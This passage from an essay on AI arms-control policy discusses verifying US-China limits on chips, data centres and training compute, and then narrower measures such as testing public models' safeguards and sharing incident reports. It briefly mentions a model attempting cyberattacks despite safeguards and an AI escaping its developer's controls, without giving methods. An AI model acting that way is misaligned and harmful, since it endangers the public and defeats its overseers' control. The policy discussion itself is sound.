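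The objection is stronger for some of these things than for others, as the table shows.

| Possible limit | How a rival could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory and sales records, since few plants make them | Smuggled chips and rented computing power |
| Large data centres | Satellite images and signs of heavy power use | What the computers are doing, and many small sites |
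| Large training runs | Records of how long chips ran and on what | Smaller runs, distillation and later improvements |
| Model weights and research ideas | No reliable check from outside | Copies, which leave nothing to count |

The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer to a treaty also depend on tracking chips. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men who had allegedly misrepresented the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such cases are as much a problem for export controls as for a treaty.

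Turning a count of chips into a limit on capability is harder. Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10^26 calculations, and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful ones a second. A developer would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days to reach the cap, and a site of that size is hard to hide. But Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. That would take about 1,200 of the same chips running for 100 days. The model scored 145 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 scored 150, and Epoch's speculative estimate is that training it took 16 times as much computation.

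The same ceiling would also restrain developers less each year. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scored about 14 points higher than the original GPT-4 with roughly a fifth of the computation. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would bring smaller sites under inspection. This would worsen Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security, because inspectors would see more of each country's commercial and military computing. Anthropic told METR that it wanted its redactions to protect information that could help other developers, so it would be very unlikely to show more to Chinese inspectors.

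### Measures that need no parity

In 1963 the negotiators avoided the problem of inspection by banning only the tests that each country could detect from outside. Public AI models can also be checked without inspections. UK AISI and CAISI reported, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Chinese testers can try to misuse public American models in the same way. The American and Chinese governments could therefore agree on the safeguards a public model must have, and each could check compliance by testing the other country's models.

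Such a rule would not cover unreleased models. It would also be weak for open-weight models, because users can download the models and remove the safeguards. For these models, governments would have to agree that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish. That would hurt Chinese companies more, since many of them rely on open release to compete, but they could still develop better models.

Each government also has its own reasons to stop criminals from stealing powerful models and to keep AI from making the decision to launch nuclear weapons. McGuire, despite his doubts about China, accepts that both countries would be in danger if a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon. Both can take precautions against that without knowing who is ahead. They could also promise not to use AI to hack each other's nuclear command systems. Neither could fully verify the promise, but breaking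 it would be dangerous for the attacker too, because a government that thought it was losing control of its missiles might fire them.

Incident reports need more care, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could reveal how its developer built it. But a useful warning can be much shorter, because the other government mainly needs to know which systems the AI has reached, whether it is still active and whom to call.
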